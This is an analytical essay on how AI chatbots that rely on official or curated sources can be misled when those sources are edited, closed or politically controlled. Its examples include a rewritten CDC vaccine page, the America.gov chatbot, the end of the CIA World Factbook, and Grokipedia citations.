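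The CDC page still has its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk, even though the page withdraws that conclusion. According to a footnote, the CDC kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

### Why trust in a domain passes the change on

Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. Developers often apply a similar rule by listing trusted domains. This usually makes sense because it excludes the blogs and planted pages that cause many problems on the open web.

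A domain rule depends on someone judging a page's publisher in advance. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a CDC page with almost exactly that title is likely to rank near the top of the search results. The model summarises whatever the page contains that day, and the system doesn't compare the text with last week's version or with other institutions' views.

The usual safeguards don't help, because the address is genuine, the publisher is official, and authorised staff made the edit. An audit of citations would find a working link to a suitable source that fully supports the answer. If the system splits pages into short passages, as many RAG systems do, it may also retrieve the old heading without the footnote, or the new key points without the heading. Two users could then get opposite answers from the same page.

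A change to a source can also affect tests that rely on it. If researchers had taken their answer key from the CDC, a chatbot that denied any link would have passed on 18 November and failed on 20 November. California's unemployment rate also changed between two official releases, but in that case the bureau was revising an estimate.

Blocking the whole CDC site would be just as crude, because the agency also publishes vaccination schedules and other material doctors need. Still, Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians have stopped sending families there, and some are writing their own guidance. A busy doctor who can recommend only one website has good reason to switch. An AI system can be more selective, and could accept the CDC's dosing advice while checking its statements about autism elsewhere.

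### What chatbots answered afterwards

Eleven months after the change, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. ChatGPT replied that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*). It also cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses, which it said are 97 percent effective, so it was still using the agency for other facts.

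The testers then tried to get ChatGPT's help in refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support that decision, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate documented side effects from retracted findings, but it listed no papers.

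This is encouraging but weak evidence. The center calls the test informal, and Ross does not state which version of ChatGPT it used or how often it repeated each question. ChatGPT may have answered from its training data, which includes decades of text written before the change, or it may have found other medical sources. The question was also easy, because the evidence on MMR is strong enough that the CDC acknowledges it even on the rewritten page. A harder test would cover the other infant vaccines and restrict the model to official sites.

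The US government has built a chatbot with that restriction. It opened America.gov on 29 September 2026 and promises "simple answers only from official government sources". The chatbot's health answers cite the agencies that Kennedy runs. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) reports that it got some right and others wrong.

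### Answers that changed within hours

America.gov also shows that an organization can control a source without controlling the answers drawn from it. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the White House's National Design Studio built the site, the General Services Administration runs it, and Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power it. The site draws on about 29,000 government websites.

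On its first morning, the America.gov chatbot contradicted President Trump, who had launched it. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show fraud had changed the outcome. It also attributed recent global warming largely to greenhouse gas emissions, which Trump has called a hoax. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began refusing "political questions", including whether Congress had impeached him and whether a court had convicted him of felonies. ABC News published the agency's report as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026).

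The chatbot's refusals were inconsistent. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that it used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to answer a question about whether grocery prices had fallen sharply in the morning, refused the same question in the afternoon, and was answering similar questions again by evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that the next day some users got an answer about the 2020 election while others got a refusal.

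Legum calls this censorship. The timing makes a deliberate change of settings plausible, but it was unclear whether the administration had intervened, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Language models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, which could explain some of the mixed results.

Whatever the cause, the chatbot had answered several of these questions from official material only hours earlier, so missing records can't explain the refusals. Someone monitoring all 29,000 websites for edits could have missed the change. A scoring scheme like CRAG's would also fail to detect it, because it scores every abstention the same, whether the system lacks the facts or its operator has told it not to answer.

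The first answers support one argument for official sources, though. The government's 29,000 websites hold records from many agencies and earlier administrations, and rewriting them all would be slow and conspicuous. This protection is weakest when one page directly answers a narrow question, because changing that page may be enough to change the answer.

### A reference book that disappeared

The World Factbook was the CIA's free guide to the population, government, economy and geography of every country. Teachers, journalists and developers used it for decades, partly because its text was in the public domain. The CIA announced in February 2026 that it had stopped publishing the Factbook, and gave no reason.

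A closure is easier to notice than an edit. Software that requests a missing page gets an error or an unexpected notice, and a well-designed system can then look elsewhere. Most of the Factbook's figures are also available from other sources, such as the World Bank and the UN. The more lasting problem is that old AI answers and school essays are harder to verify, because readers can no longer open the cited pages at their original addresses.

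Copies solve part of the problem. Archives can keep the Factbook online indefinitely because nobody needs permission to republish it. Its figure for Chad's area will stay accurate for a long time, but its population figure becomes a little less accurate every year, and a model that reads an undated copy may present the old population as current.

Users are left with less when they lose access to a proprietary source. When OpenAI closed ChatGPT's plug-in system, users lost that connection to Wolfram|Alpha, although the data was unaffected, and they had no legal right to copy the database and keep using it.

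### A dismissal at the statistics bureau

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

Revisions like these are routine. The first estimate relies on the employers who have replied by the deadline, and the bureau updates it as more replies arrive. Career staff collect the data and calculate the figures, so replacing the commissioner does not by itself change them. But the dismissal gave later commissioners a reason to fear publishing bad news, so readers could reasonably wonder whether that fear had any effect.

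None of this appears in the data a program receives when it requests the unemployment rate. The program gets a number in the same field as before, with no measure of how much people trust it. An AI system should not discard the series because of a political dispute, or assume from the bureau's past reputation that the figures are still reliable. Better evidence of a problem would be an unexplained change of method, protests or resignations by the statisticians, or a growing gap between the official figures and independent ones, such as those from payroll companies.

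The America.gov chatbot's answers are limited evidence that the bureau was still publishing unwelcome figures a year later. AFP reported that on 30 September 2026 the chatbot cited the bureau's price index to reject Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden had been the worst ever. That answer relied mainly on price data from before the dismissal, so it provides little evidence about newer figures. The grocery answer is more relevant because it covered prices since January 2025.

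### Who decides

| Source | Who decides what it contains | What a critic can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfram\|Alpha | The company's staff | Complain to the company |
| Data Commons | Google chooses the publishers, and the publishers decide the figures | Complain to either, or set up another version of the software |
| Wikidata | Volunteers | Change the entry or argue for a change in public |
| A state agency | Officials, under political leaders | File a correction request, sue or vote |
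| The open web | Publishers write the pages and search companies rank them | Publish a competing page and hope that it ranks |

A government can fund a source without controlling it. The Icelandic government pays for Evrópuvefur, but a university runs it independently. How a source is governed matters more than who owns it, and the CDC case shows that an agency has little protection if a minister can bypass its specialists and order a change to a scientific page.

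Wikidata and Wikipedia are harder to close than the other sources because their licences allow anyone to copy the contents. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts both, sells large companies a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which provides fast, dependable delivery of the content and technical support. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among the customers. They could still copy the content for free if they stopped paying, and paying gives them no say over articles, which volunteers continue to write. If the foundation came to depend on a few AI companies, however, it could find it awkward to oppose them, for instance over how they credit its volunteers.

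Grokipedia is presented as an encyclopedia but is controlled very differently. Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025, and the company's language model, Grok, writes the articles. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as Iranian organisations, but not when the newspaper asked about several well-known falsehoods. Chatbots also cited the Pravda network on obscure subjects.

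The newspaper's test was small and can't show how often ordinary users see such citations. An article written by Grok may be accurate, but a reader who sees an encyclopedia cited will probably assume that a person checked the entry, when one company's model may be repeating a mistake made by another's. Whoever sets Grok's instructions can also influence thousands of articles at once, which no Wikipedia editor can do.

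### Answerable power and hidden power

The case for curation is that somebody has to answer for errors, while the open web as a whole has nobody to receive a request for correction. After the CDC changed its page, critics knew which agency to blame and could quote its old and new wording side by side. On 23 November Larson (2025), a scientist with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, sent the health department a complaint that went through the page claim by claim and demanded its removal. The department lists the complaint on its website among its requests for correction.

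Accountability did not lead to a correction, however. The department defended the page, and the official whose decision people were challenging also ran the department that received the complaint. Mistakes also spread further when a few authorities have control, because doctors, schools and software all rely on them. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist quoted in the article that POZ reposted, predicted that people would cite the new page as evidence.

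Kennedy could change the CDC's page but not the pediatricians' statement, the news coverage or the original studies. A chatbot with access to all of them can discover that the CDC disagrees with the other sources. This is an advantage of the open web, and the Pennsylvania test is at least consistent with it.

Many people can publish on the web, but a few search companies decide which pages a model sees, and they don't publish their full ranking rules. If one of them moved the pediatricians' statement from third place to thirtieth, there would be no edited page to compare with an earlier version, and the pediatricians might never find out. The CDC's decision was worse than most ranking changes, but outsiders could detect it in a day.

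A curated source is preferable when its keeper has little stake in the answer and outsiders can inspect the record, as with the boiling point of a chemical. When the keeper has a political or commercial interest in the subject, sources it cannot change or close become more valuable, even if each is less authoritative.

### What could limit the damage

Archives are the cheapest remedy. A system that stored dated copies of important pages could detect that a conclusion had reversed and check whether the new version cited new research. On the CDC page, it would have found a list of reviews that ended in 2021, which is a good reason to alert a human editor. But an archive can't determine which version is right, and a system that always preferred the older text would reject scientific progress. Archived pages also wouldn't have recorded America.gov's refusals. Tracking those would require the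 operator to publish the chatbot's instructions and a log of changes to them.

Using several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose a system finds five pages on vaccines and autism. Three are from the health department and repeat the new CDC wording, one is from the pediatricians' academy, and one is a review by foreign researchers. Counting each page as a vote favours the new wording three to two, but counting the department's pages as one source makes it two to one against. To group pages this way, the system needs a record of who controls each publisher, which a list of domain names doesn't provide.

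Published editing rules help outsiders object to a change, but someone independent has to judge the objection. The CDC justified its change by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. Larson said the same page contained false and misleading statements. The dispute could not be settled under that law while the department was judging its own work. Wikidata's public edit history is more useful here because any volunteer can reverse a change.

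Letting users choose their sources would take some power away from whoever compiles the default list. For example, a parent could ask for answers from pediatricians' organisations in several countries. The Icelandic list of preferred domains had only a small effect, so instructions in a prompt may not be enough. People who distrust vaccines could also select only sites that agree with them. A reasonable compromise is to let users add or remove sources but still tell them when a major medical body disagrees with the ones they picked.
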